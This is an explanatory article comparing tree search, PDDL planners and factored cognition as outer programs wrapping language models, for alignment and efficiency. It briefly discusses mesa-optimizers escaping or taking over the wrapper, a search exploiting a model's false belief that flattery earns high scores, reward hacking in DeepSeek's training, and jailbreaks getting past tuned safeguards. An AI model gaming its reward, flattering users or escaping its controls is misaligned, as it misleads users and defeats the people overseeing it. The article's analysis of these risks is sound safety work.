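# Combining language models with symbolic planners or factored cognition instead of tree search

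## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Users see its input and output but cannot read the computation in between, so they treat the model as a black box. Developers often call the model from an outer program, ordinary code that controls when the model receives a request, what the request contains and what happens to the reply. Sometimes this program is a few lines that pass a question along. In other systems, it searches through possible courses of action and calls the model during the search.

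Several methods can organise that work. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations, estimates their value by sampling, and spends more effort on the promising ones. A symbolic planner starts from an explicit description of the available actions and their consequences, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The best method for a language model depends partly on how often the program has to call the model, and partly on how much of the process a person can follow.

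### King's post and the reply to it

The choice came up in the comments under Christopher King's *Proposal* (2023), posted on 20 April on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). King began by complaining that it is difficult to understand what goal a system has after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method, which was used to train ChatGPT, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

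King compared the proposed agent to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. According to LessWrong's *AIXI*, it is roughly the agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, then searches for the strategy with the most future reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need infinite computing power, but its goal takes one line to write down. King wanted something similar that people could build. In the proposed agent, the language model replaces AIXI's ideal predictor, and MCTS replaces its perfect choice of strategy. The search runs over possible conversations, and the goal is the score a human gives at the end.

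King had fairly modest hopes for this. At best, it would be a slightly easier system in which to study alignment and still be competitive with RLHF. Otherwise, it would be a source of intuitions about RLHF models. One reply objected that RLHF already does something very similar, because it trains a model to steer text towards higher reward while staying close to what the original model would have written. If so, the main difference is that King's agent does some of its steering in search code that a person can read, rather than only in a network's weights.

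King generalized that point to the question of which program should be outermost. With plugins, the language model is the outer agent and decides when to use tools such as a calculator or a web search. King preferred the reverse, with a conventional program as the outer agent and the language model as a component. One candidate for the outer program was an expert system, which runs on explicit rules and might call the model for forecasts. King's reason was that "we can more easily reuse old alignment work".

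King spells out little of the argument, so what follows is a reconstruction. Much older alignment work concerns agents with an explicit goal and an explicit procedure for pursuing it. LessWrong lists dozens of posts on one such agent, AIXI, including a 2016 post by Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction. Results about these agents apply to a new system only if it has the same parts in recognisable form. A search program with a written objective has them, but in a chatbot with plugins, whatever plays the role of a goal is somewhere in the network.

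The weak step is the assumption that the outermost component controls the system. King also raised this doubt, asking whether other agents might be "hiding inside the LLM" and try to escape. *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, another LessWrong proposal, grants that a mesa-optimizer (a part of the model that has learned to pursue an objective of its own) could take over the wrapper, but leaves open how real the danger is. The assumption can also fail in a more ordinary way. If the outer program is just a loop that prompts the model for the next action and carries it out, the model makes the decisions, and theory about the loop would tell us almost nothing about how the system behaves.

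A commenter shared King's wish for a symbolic wrapper and hoped it could serve as an "interpretable bridge between the black-box model and the real world". But the commenter doubted that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was the right algorithm, and suggested something closer to a "GOFAI planner" that calls the model and parses its outputs, similar to factored cognition. GOFAI is short for "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition of programs that manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules. The commenter thought this design "might be better and much more computationally efficient". The suggestion is only two sentences long, with no figures or worked design, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

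### Planning with three blocks

*Thinking Fast and Slow LLMs and PDDL* (Towards Data Science, 2024) introduces symbolic planning with a task from the early days of AI research, rearranging a tower of blocks. The example has three blocks. C sits on A, and B stands by itself on the table. The goal is to build a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Only one block may move at a time, and only if nothing lies on it.

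A *state* is one complete arrangement of the blocks; three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways. An *action* turns one state into another. Three actions are possible at the start: put C on the table, put C on B, or put B on C. The *goal* is a condition on states, here that A is on B and B is on C. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. The shortest plan here is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

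If we draw every choice as a branch, we get a *search tree*. It contains 3 sequences of one move, 10 of two moves and 31 of three, and exactly one of the 31 ends at the goal. Many sequences lead back to an earlier arrangement, so a planner that records the arrangements it has already examined never has to examine more than 13. But with ten blocks, that limit rises to 58,941,091.

The search therefore needs a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to look first. A crude heuristic counts the goal conditions that do not yet hold. At the start the count is two. Putting C on the table leaves it at two, but putting B on C reduces it to one, so a planner that follows the count starts with the wrong move. A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the only legal move is to take B off again. The planner loses some time, but it still finds the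 answer if it has kept the other branches to explore later.

The same example shows a difficulty with splitting up a task. Suppose one worker has to get A onto B, another has to get B onto C, and each ignores the other. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again before B can move. If B goes onto C first, both end up on top of A. Each half is easy, but the order matters, and neither worker can work out the order from their half alone. Factored cognition relies on pieces that are mostly independent, so a planner "similar to" factored cognition needs some way to handle pieces that depend on each other.

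Planners usually receive their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file defines the types of objects, the possible relationships between them and the available actions; a task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the blocks, one of the actions in the domain file could look like this:

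```
(:action stack-from-table
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x)
                     (clear ?x)
                     (clear ?y)
                     (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y)
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?y))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks. Before the move, the first block must be on the table, both must be clear (nothing on top of them), and they must be different blocks. Afterwards, the first block is on the second and no longer on the table, and the second is no longer clear. A planner replaces the placeholders with actual blocks, checks whether the preconditions hold in the current state and, if they do, applies the effects to get the next state. It repeats this until it reaches a state in which the goal holds, then returns the actions that led there.

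A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid under the formal description, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. If the action above lacked the line with the equals sign, a sound planner asked to get B off the table could return the single step of stacking B on B. That plan obeys every rule in the file, but no one could carry it out. Soundness is a guarantee about the search, so whoever wrote the file is still responsible for whether it matches the world.

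A complete planner will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may take too long to be practical. Corrêa and colleagues gave three strong classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, on 360 tasks that included block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The best planner solved 234 of them.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model that writes out a plan directly guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. They ran every plan from a model through VAL, a separate validation program, and discarded those that failed. This check restores soundness because no invalid plan gets past it, but it doesn't restore completeness, because a validator can't help when the model fails to produce a valid plan.

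### Two claims, and what would test them

The commenter's remark about efficiency and the remark about an interpretable bridge are separate claims, and one could be true without the other.

The claim about efficiency is easier to test. King had conceded in the same discussion that the MCTS agent "requires many samples" and would work best with a small language model. A natural measure is the number of model calls, where one call is a request to the language model and its reply. A program that asks the model to judge every position in the tree of blocks down to three moves makes 45 calls, one for the starting state and then 3, 10 and 31 for the positions after one, two and three moves. If the program instead asks the model for a PDDL description and leaves the search to a planner, it makes one call.

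This comparison overstates the planner's advantage, though. MCTS is designed to avoid visiting every position, and a single call is of little use if it returns a faulty description. The planner also needs computation of its own. In *LLM planners hybridisation for friendly AGI*, a LessWrong post with a similar design, the author expects a naive version to run into combinatorial explosion "almost immediately", which is the growth from 13 arrangements to nearly 59 million. Still, planners need much less computing power than language models. The planners in the study by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the study, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. These figures compare planners with models that plan alone, so they support the commenter only indirectly. Direct evidence would come from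 running MCTS and a planner around the same language model on the same tasks, and comparing the number of calls at the same success rate. Such a test would also have to report the length of the calls, since one very long reply can take more computation than dozens of short ones.

It is unclear whether the commenter meant interpretability as a point in favour of planners over MCTS. On a strict reading, the commenter wanted an interpretable bridge from any symbolic wrapper, and called the planner "better" without saying how. It seems fair to assume that "better" includes being a better bridge. But MCTS can be inspected too. It runs on ordinary code, and anyone can look up which branches it explored and how each one scored, though not why the model rated one continuation above another. A planner has an advantage here if its decisions rest on written conditions such as `(clear ?y)`, but it loses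 that advantage wherever it uses the model's judgments without checking them.

The relevant evidence is therefore how well people or programs can use the record of a run. Researchers could plant errors in the records of both kinds of system and measure how many of them readers find, and how fast. They could also ask readers to predict what the system will do after a small change to the task. Readability alone is not enough evidence. Some plans are too long for anyone to read, and the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues includes tasks whose plans exceed 1,000 steps, although a validator can check even those mechanically. A model's explanation of its answer can also be readable without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

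Any design that combines a language model with an outer program raises three questions: whose output determines the next step, how many model calls a solution takes, and what in the record a person can read or a person or program can check against explicit rules. In King's agent, the search code chooses each step using the model's estimates, a solution takes many calls, and the record is a tree of conversations with scores. The commenter's sketch gives control of the steps to the planner but leaves the other two questions open, because it does not specify what the model would provide to the planner. That could be a description of the problem, a way of breaking it down, a candidate plan, or even the code for the search.

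## Monte Carlo tree search over a language model

King's agent uses MCTS, an algorithm best known from board games, to choose each step. DeepMind's AlphaGo used it to beat some of the world's best Go players. No computer can follow every possible game of Go to its end, and for decades nobody could write a good rule for judging a half-finished position. MCTS avoids both problems by simulating many games from the current position and keeping statistics on how they turn out.

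### The four steps and the selection formula

The program repeats the same four steps until it reaches a set number of rounds or runs out of time. Programmers often call one round a rollout.

In the first step, *selection*, the program starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and picks one recorded move at each level until it reaches a position it has not yet explored. In the *expansion* step, it adds the moves available there as new branches. In the *simulation* step, it plays from one of the new positions to the end of the game, using random or roughly sensible moves. Finally, it *backs up* the result by adding one to the visit count of every move on the path and updating each move's average value.

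During selection, the program has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves that it has hardly tried. A common way to do this is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), a formula that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use it to search over a language model. In slightly simplified notation, the program chooses the move *a* with the largest value of

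```
Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )
```

Here *s* is the current position and Q(s, a) is the average result of the rollouts that took move *a* from it. N(s) is the number of visits to *s*, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried *a* from *s*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant *w* sets its size.

Suppose a program has run 20 rollouts on the three-block problem, where C starts on top of A. Results range from 0 to 1, and *w* is 1.

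| First move | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C onto B | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| B onto C | 2 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 1.52 |

The program selects B onto C, even though that move has the worst average, because two visits are very little evidence. If the new rollout fails and scores 0, its average drops to 0.20 and its total to 1.207. The program then selects C onto B, whose total is now 1.212. With *w* at 0.1 instead of 1, the program would have selected C to the table from the start. As rollouts accumulate, most visits go to the moves with the highest averages.

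In a board game, the rules determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won. A conversation has no such rules, so King's agent gets all of this from the language model.

### How King's agent searches a conversation

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model from 2019, picks each token from about 50,000 options. A search that treated all of them as equally promising would spend nearly all its time on gibberish.

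The agent in *Proposal* avoids this by searching over compressed messages. King compresses them with arithmetic coding, a standard method that gives more likely text a shorter code, and uses the language model's own probabilities to determine what is likely. Text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a one-in-eight reply takes 3 bits and a one-in-a-million reply takes about 20.

Suppose only four replies are possible: "yes" with probability 1/2, "no" with 1/4, and "perhaps" and "purple" with 1/8 each. Suitable codes would be 0, 10, 110 and 111. If the search picks each bit by flipping a coin, it produces "yes" half the time and "purple" one time in eight, matching the model's probabilities. If it picked among the four words with equal probability, it would try "purple" as often as "yes". Compression therefore puts ordinary text a few moves from the root, while the search can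 still reach strange text through a longer, more specific sequence of moves.

King's program also uses compressed messages for the user's turns. It picks their symbols at random, whereas a chess program usually picks the best reply for its opponent. Decoding the random symbols gives messages that the model predicts a user would write. The game ends when the user gives the agent a score, which the model also predicts during the search.

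King starts with a raw model, trained only to predict text, and suggests fine-tuning it on real users' replies so that it predicts them better. Programmers could also fine-tune it on the agent's own messages. King warns that this might train a powerful agent into the model, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the agent in the outer program.

This design is attractive because the agent's goal, like AIXI's, fits in one line of code that a programmer wrote and can change, whereas an RLHF model has no such line. King points out that RLHF usually makes a model myopic, meaning it aims for a good rating on its next reply rather than planning the whole conversation. King's agent does plan ahead, but a programmer could make it myopic by asking the user to score every message and having the search consider only the next score.

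However, the search uses the model's prediction of the human's score, not the score itself. A message counts as good if the model predicts a high score for it, whether or not a real person would like it. King mentions a similar dependence in a version of the agent that can run code. If the agent writes a program to check the temperature, the model has to predict the temperature to plan around the program's output.

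The commenters also disagreed about whether the agent would be safe. One argued that a working method for turning language models into utility maximisers (agents that pursue a single score as far as they can) would be very dangerous. Another replied that the agent only navigates text and does not act in the real world. This reply is reassuring for a pure chatbot, but much less so for the version that can run code.

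### Reasoning via Planning and its relatives

King didn't build the agent, but a month after the post, Hao and colleagues published experiments with a closely related method called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP searches over reasoning steps instead of compressed messages. In a maths problem, an action is a smaller question and the next state adds its answer. In a block puzzle, an action moves a block and the next state describes the new arrangement.

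The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes how RAP uses one model to propose actions, predict the states they lead to and help score them. The score can combine the probability the model assigns to an action, how often it gives the same answer when prompted repeatedly, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct.

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on block puzzles with at most five blocks, using Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-33B. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps in a single reply. Chain-of-thought solved 17% of the two-step puzzles, 2% of the four-step puzzles and none of the six-step ones. With 20 rollouts, RAP solved 100%, 88% and 42%. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the model solved only 23%, 7% and 0% when it wrote ten separate plans for each puzzle and any working plan counted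 as a solution. Averaged over all the puzzles, LLaMA-33B with RAP beat GPT-4 without search, although the two were nearly level on the six-step puzzles (42% against 40%).

On block puzzles, though, RAP was already partly symbolic, because its search relied on ordinary code. The code listed the legal moves by applying the rules, so the model never had to work out what was allowed. It also compared each predicted arrangement with the goal and gave a very large reward when every condition held.

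RAP had less outside help on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and its advantage was smaller. Chain-of-thought got 29.4% right, and RAP with ten rollouts got 48.6%. But a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers, which involves no tree, got 46.8%. RAP reached 51.6% when it also combined the answers from its rollouts.

Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues published in the same month as RAP, is a simpler method. The model proposes several possible next "thoughts", each a coherent piece of text, and rates the partial solutions. The outer program keeps the best few at each level (beam search), or follows the most promising one and backtracks if it fails (depth-first search). The method doesn't run simulations to the end or keep visit counts, so a low rating early on can permanently remove a good branch.

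Language Agent Tree Search, also from 2023, returns to MCTS and connects it to an outside environment, such as a website or a set of tests for a piece of code. The model still proposes actions and rates states, but the environment determines what each action does. After a failed attempt, the model writes a comment on what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts. To try other branches, the program has to be able to return to earlier situations, which is easy when testing code but impossible after sending an email.

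### Counting the calls

The compute RAP needs depends on the number of rollouts *N*, the number of successors *d* that the program generates from each state, and the depth *L* of a rollout. In the worst case, each rollout generates *d* successors at each of *L* levels, so *N* rollouts generate *N* × *d* × *L* successors. With 10 rollouts, 3 successors per state and a depth of 4, that is 120 successors.

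Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, give the same formula as the order of magnitude for RAP's model calls. The exact count can be higher because, in RAP's general algorithm, every successor needs an action, a next state and a reward. If each takes its own call, the total rises to 360, and asking the same question repeatedly to measure the model's confidence adds more. The count can also be lower, because a rollout that passes through a known part of the tree reuses the stored results. On a very small problem, the formula therefore overestimates the count by a lot. The three-block tree, searched to a depth of three moves, has only 44 positions below the start, so a program that stores its results needs to generate at most 44 successors, however many rollouts it runs.

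Katz and colleagues calculate that Tree of Thoughts makes 60 language model calls on a number puzzle. The program keeps 5 partial solutions at each of 3 levels and generates 3 continuations of each. It takes 15 calls to generate the continuations and 45 to rate them.

King gives no figures for the conversational agent, but a rough calculation shows why it would need a lot of computation. Suppose each rollout simulates ten more messages and then scores the conversation, using one model call for each message and one for the score. A search with 1,000 rollouts could then need up to 11,000 calls to choose a single message.

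These numbers make the commenter's claim about efficiency look plausible, but settling it would require a comparison at equal success rates, which they don't provide. RAP's result on the maths problems isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because ten rollouts use far more calls than ten votes. The majority vote might catch up if it could use as many calls.

### When the search believes the model's mistakes

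The main objection to MCTS over a language model is that the search may have no source of information besides the model. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, searched with the exact rules of chess, shogi and Go, so a search that reached the end of the game got the true result even if the neural network had misjudged the position. MuZero, a later program, had to learn the effects of moves, but it kept playing real games, which exposed its mistakes. In King's agent, the model predicts both the conversation and its score. If it wrongly predicts that flattery always earns full marks, the search will not correct the error.

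More search can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 possible replies are equally good, but the model's estimate of each one's score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 points too high on average, compared with about 1.5 points for ten replies. This does no harm when all the replies are equally good, but if the model greatly overestimates a few bad ones, a thorough search is more likely to find and choose one. Averaging over many rollouts doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in each.

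The counterargument is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model that rarely finds a solution may still recognise one when the search produces it. RAP offers some support. Its accuracy on the maths problems rose from 40.0% with one rollout to 48.6% with ten, so more search helped, at least on this small scale.

Hao and colleagues also varied the signals that guide the search, and the results partly support the objection. On block puzzles, the success rate was 2% with no signal and only 14% with the model's own evaluation of whether a step was correct. The probability of the action gave 46%, the comparison with the goal gave 21%, and the two together gave 88%. Even the comparison with the goal isn't fully independent of the model, because it uses an arrangement that the model predicted.

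On 300 maths problems, the researchers added the probability of the action to a signal based on the model's confidence in its answers. This raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.3% with one rollout, but lowered it from 44.7% to 42.3% with ten. A longer search exploiting a flawed signal would produce this pattern, but the drop amounts to about seven problems, so it could easily be chance.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported a better-known setback in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name, has a section on failed attempts. In one, the team tried to copy AlphaZero's cycle, in which search finds better moves, the network learns from them, and the improved network makes the next search better. (Alignment researchers have compared this cycle with amplification, an idea related to factored cognition.) The team had the language model divide its answers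 into marked steps, used MCTS with a trained value model to find answers, and then trained both models on the results.

The team ran into two obstacles. First, text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. Second, the search depended on the value model at every step, and the team found it hard to train one that could judge small steps of reasoning. Without such a model, they could not start the cycle that had worked so well for Go.

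DeepSeek's report cautions that these failures don't prove the methods incapable of producing good reasoning models, and says that MCTS can improve answers at the time of use if a trained value model guides it. That is closer to what RAP does, and King's agent doesn't need the training cycle either. But both need a way to judge unfinished text, which DeepSeek had trouble with. DeepSeek also found that reward hacking (getting high rewards without doing the task well) was inevitable when it used a learned model to reward individual reasoning steps. Rules that check the final answer worked much better.

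Tree search has a stronger record where an outside program supplies the signal. For AlphaZero, that signal came from the rules of the game. In formal mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) combined a language model with a form of MCTS, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, tested the results. Lean rejects wrong proofs, however many the model proposes and however convincing they look, so a longer search is much safer. Like a sound planner's guarantee, this check only covers the problem as someone wrote it down.

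In a conversation, only the human can judge what King's agent does, and the human gives a score only after the agent has acted. Fine-tuning on real replies and scores would help, but it can't correct the model about messages that nobody has sent yet, and a search for unusually high scores is likely to select such messages.

### Ways to make fewer calls

More recent work has tried to make tree search cheaper. One approach stops asking the model to rate each step. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, adapt Levin tree search, an older algorithm, to language models. A model already assigns a probability to the text it generates, and the program uses that number to decide where to search. It always expands the state with the lowest cost, where

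```
cost = depth of the state / probability of the path to it
```

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to a first step A and 0.4 to an alternative B. Their ratios of depth to path probability are 1/0.6 = 1.7 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the program expands A first because its ratio is lower. If A leads to two equally likely steps, each has a path probability of 0.3 and a ratio of 2/0.3 = 6.7, so the program expands B next. If B has a continuation with probability 0.9, its ratio is 2/0.36 = 5.6, and the program expands it before anything below A. A depth-first search would have explored everything below A before trying B.

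King's compression also uses the model's probabilities to make likely text easy to reach. Levin tree search does this without rollouts, and it guarantees that the number of states it expands before reaching an ending is at most the lowest cost of any ending in the tree it samples. If that cost is 5.6 and each expansion produces up to three thoughts, the model generates no more than 16 thoughts. The guarantee covers only reaching an ending, which may be a wrong answer.

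Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on four small models, with budgets large enough for depth-first search to reach an ending on every problem. On PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.4% of problems with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. On four-step block puzzles, it solved 28.6% with Levin tree search and 19.0% with depth-first search. Levin tree search did at least as well in every setting, but many scores were low, and on the longest puzzles some models solved nothing with either method. Pendurkar and Sharon left out MCTS because it is known to need many samples, so their study doesn't show how many calls Levin tree search would save compared with RAP at the same success rate.

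Another approach is to prune the tree by novelty. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) prompt the model to judge whether each new state is novel compared with those already in the tree, and discard it if it isn't. Each check requires an extra model call, so the method saves computation only if it prunes enough of the tree.

The method sometimes reduces token use. On 50 block puzzles, with depth-first search and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before each reply, average use fell from 330,000 tokens to 18,000, but the number of puzzles solved also fell, from 47 to 42. On a set of delivery problems, token use fell from 69,000 to 9,000 and the number solved rose from 47 to 48. Token use changed little on hard maths problems, and in one block-puzzle setup where the model did not reason before replying, it more than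 doubled to over a million.

A separate test suggests that the savings come mostly from noticing duplicate states, which a symbolic planner does without any model calls. The Qwen3 model made the right decision in all 50 cases when most of the states to discard were duplicates. When the researchers removed the duplicates and asked it to recognise states that a classical planner would discard for lack of novelty, it got at most 1 of 50 right. For block puzzles, at least, this supports the commenter's suspicion that tree search was using a language model for work that ordinary code does better.

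Whether search is needed also depends on the model. Hamm and Ajanovic found that GPT-5, without tree search, solved every block puzzle they gave it.

### What a person can read in the tree

A finished search leaves a record of the moves it tried as well as an answer. The table of block moves shows that the program tried moving C to the table 12 times and B onto C only twice, so its judgment of the second move rests on little evidence. A reader can also follow a losing branch to see where its value dropped. In RAP's block puzzles, a program could replay each move under the real rules and find the first arrangement that the model got wrong.

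An average value of 0.50 after six rollouts could mean three successes and three failures, or six mediocre results, and only the record of the separate rollouts shows which. Visit counts don't always show why the program gave a particular answer, either. Hao and colleagues describe three ways to choose the answer: follow the moves with the highest values, take the single rollout with the highest reward, or take the endpoint with the most visits. They often got the best results from the rollout with the highest reward, so the answer may come from a branch that the search hardly visited. This method is also the most sensitive to a single overestimated reward.

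King's agent would be harder to read. Its moves are symbols in a compressed message, so a point in the tree may represent an incomplete code that could still become many different sentences. A programmer would have to decode complete messages and group the statistics by message before a reader could make sense of the search. With 1,000 simulated conversations for each reply, a person could read only a sample.

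The most important gap is still that the tree doesn't show what in a reply led the model to predict a score of 0.9. It also leaves out options that the program never sampled. If the program samples three possible steps and the right one would have been the fourth, a reader can't tell from the tree that an important option is missing.

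## The language model as translator for a classical planner

A language model could translate the task for the commenter's "GOFAI planner". The model turns a request into PDDL, an ordinary planner finds the plan, and the model puts the plan back into words. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) described such a system in *LLM+P*, in the same month as King's post. They argued that language models are poor planners but good translators, and that PDDL is just another language to translate into.

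### A household request in three steps

Liu and colleagues tried the system on a home robot with a single gripper. The robot stands at a coffee table. The user asks it to take a mustard bottle from the table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can on a side table.

A human expert writes the domain file before the request, and every later task uses the same file. The prompt includes a simple example task in English with its PDDL version.

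In the first step, the model writes the problem file. Shortened and rearranged, the main part looks like this:

```
(:init (robot-at coffee-table)
       (hand-empty)
       (at soup-can side-table)
       (at mustard-bottle coffee-table)
       ...)
(:goal (and (at soup-can recycle-bin)
            (at mustard-bottle pantry)))
```

The full file also gives the distances between places and an instruction to minimise the total cost.

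In the second step, a planner receives both files and searches for the plan with the lowest cost. The side table and the recycling bin are on the way to the pantry, so the robot takes the bottle along. It can hold only one thing, so it puts the bottle down, drops the can in the bin, picks the bottle up again and carries it to the pantry. This plan has a cost of 22. When the language model planned the task alone, the robot went to the pantry first and came back for the can. That plan had a cost of 31.

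In the third step, the model turns the planner's list of actions into English. A program could also send the list straight to the robot.

The language model is called twice and does not choose the order of the actions. It does set the planner's goal, but anyone who learns a little PDDL can check the goal's two lines.

### Results from 2023

Liu and colleagues tested the method on seven domains from the International Planning Competition, with 20 tasks in each. GPT-4 was the language model, and Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, searched for plans with a limit of 200 seconds. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote plans directly, and a version of Tree of Thoughts used GPT-4 to search for them. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method found a correct plan, optimal or not.

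| Domain | GPT-4 alone, with an example | Tree of Thoughts | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 5 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Building structures from blocks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 0 | 90 |

That adds up to 97 of 140 tasks for LLM+P, 24 for GPT-4 alone and 5 for Tree of Thoughts.

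This comes close to a direct test of the commenter's efficiency claim, because a tree search and a planner used the same model on the same tasks. Tree of Thoughts ran out of time on most tasks because it called GPT-4 so many times, and GPT-4 often failed to recognise whether a plan had reached the goal. But Tree of Thoughts isn't MCTS, and LLM+P had the large advantage of a domain file written by an expert. The result supports the commenter for domains whose rules someone has already written down. It also dates from 2023, and newer models plan much better on their own.

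Without the example in the prompt, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one block puzzle, GPT-4 used a condition called `empty` that the domain file didn't contain, and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. Most of the failures that remained when the example was included had similar causes. In the floor-tile domain, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots couldn't move between them and the planner found no plan.

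### Hard constraints as a safety design

*LLM planners hybridisation for friendly AGI*, a LessWrong post by the user installgentoo, proposed the same pipeline as a way to make AI safer, and cited LLM+P as evidence that it could work. Installgentoo argued that developers try to make black boxes safe by tuning them, but users keep finding prompts that get the models to break their rules (jailbreaking). Installgentoo also saw no reason why tuning should carry over to bigger models. A planner, by contrast, could have hard constraints. It would either work under a formal definition of not harming humans or apply sentiment analysis (an automatic rating of how positive or negative a text is) to each step of its planning.

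In PDDL, the simplest hard constraint is a precondition. Suppose the home robot must never drive up to a place where someone is standing. The expert could write its movement like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (free-of-people ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
               (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

If someone is standing at the side table, the starting state doesn't contain `(free-of-people side-table)`. No action in the file can add that fact, so no valid plan includes a move to the side table. The goal includes the soup can, so the planner will report that it can't achieve the goal, regardless of the prompt.

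If the language model writes the problem file, a prompt might still lead it to mark an occupied place as free of people. Programmers could take that fact from a motion sensor instead, but the constraint would still hold only for the starting state in the file. A classical planner assumes that only its own actions change the world, so the plan makes no allowance for a child who walks in halfway through.

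The wording of the precondition matters too, because planners treat any fact missing from the starting state as false. With `(free-of-people ?to)`, if the language model omits a fact, the robot stays out of a place that may well be safe. With `(not (person-at ?to))`, if the model omits a person, the planner could send the robot into an occupied place. The first version is safer because GPT-4's typical mistake in LLM+P was to leave facts out.

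Many rules don't fit into a single precondition. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning tasks, such as requiring the robot to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Expressing this in ordinary PDDL changes every action in the file: moving the red block has to add a fact that the yellow block is due, every other action has to require that no block is due, and moving the yellow block has to remove the fact. The goal must also require that no block is due, or a plan could end right after the red block is moved. Across four models and four formal languages, the constraints consistently cut performance by about half, both when models translated the task and when they planned directly. This is a problem for safety designs that depend on translating constraints correctly.

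### The author's doubts and a reply

installgentoo listed several ways in which the proposal could fail. STRIPS, the early planning language on which the design relies, is very primitive, and more expressive languages would need planners built almost from scratch. Hand-built planning might also lose to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Then there is the combinatorial explosion mentioned earlier. The post suggests that language models could take over parts of the planning to reduce these problems. This would bring black boxes back, but they could be smaller and easier to interpret.

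More recent evidence suggests that the choice of language is a real problem, but for a somewhat different reason than installgentoo gave. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) covers tasks such as cooking, in which steps take time and can overlap. PDDL2.1, a later version of PDDL, can express durations, and planners for it exist. But when language models translated the tasks into PDDL2.1, they captured only about 10% of the dependencies between steps, compared with about 99% when they translated the same tasks for CP-SAT, a solver that takes durations and ordering rules directly. PDDL2.1 could handle many of the tasks once their structure was explicit, so the main difficulty was often the translation.

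A commenter replied that there is no way to strictly formalise not harming humans, and expected people to ask how the design was any safer. The example above shows the difficulty. Keeping the robot away from people prevents collisions, but it doesn't stop the robot from leaving a knife within a child's reach. The expert would have to foresee each kind of harm and find every action that could cause it.

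The commenter, who had made a similar proposal in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, preferred rules written in natural language, such as a rule against harming humans, though the rules would probably be much more elaborate than that. The system would check its own plans against the rules, and people would then review the plans with the help of AI tools. The commenter expected planning to be a loose search through the model's statements about what might happen, and conceded that this leaves more to the black box. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, another post by the commenter, covers the system's review of its own plans.

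Natural-language rules can cover a knife that nobody thought to put in the domain file, but a model has to judge whether they apply, and a clever prompt might mislead the reviewer as well as the planner. A precondition covers fewer cases, but a prompt can't override it. A designer could use both, with preconditions for the few dangers that are easy to define and model review for everything else. installgentoo's second option, sentiment analysis, was already a form of model review. installgentoo ended the exchange by asking whether the commenter wanted to build a demo with GPT-4 and Fast Downward.

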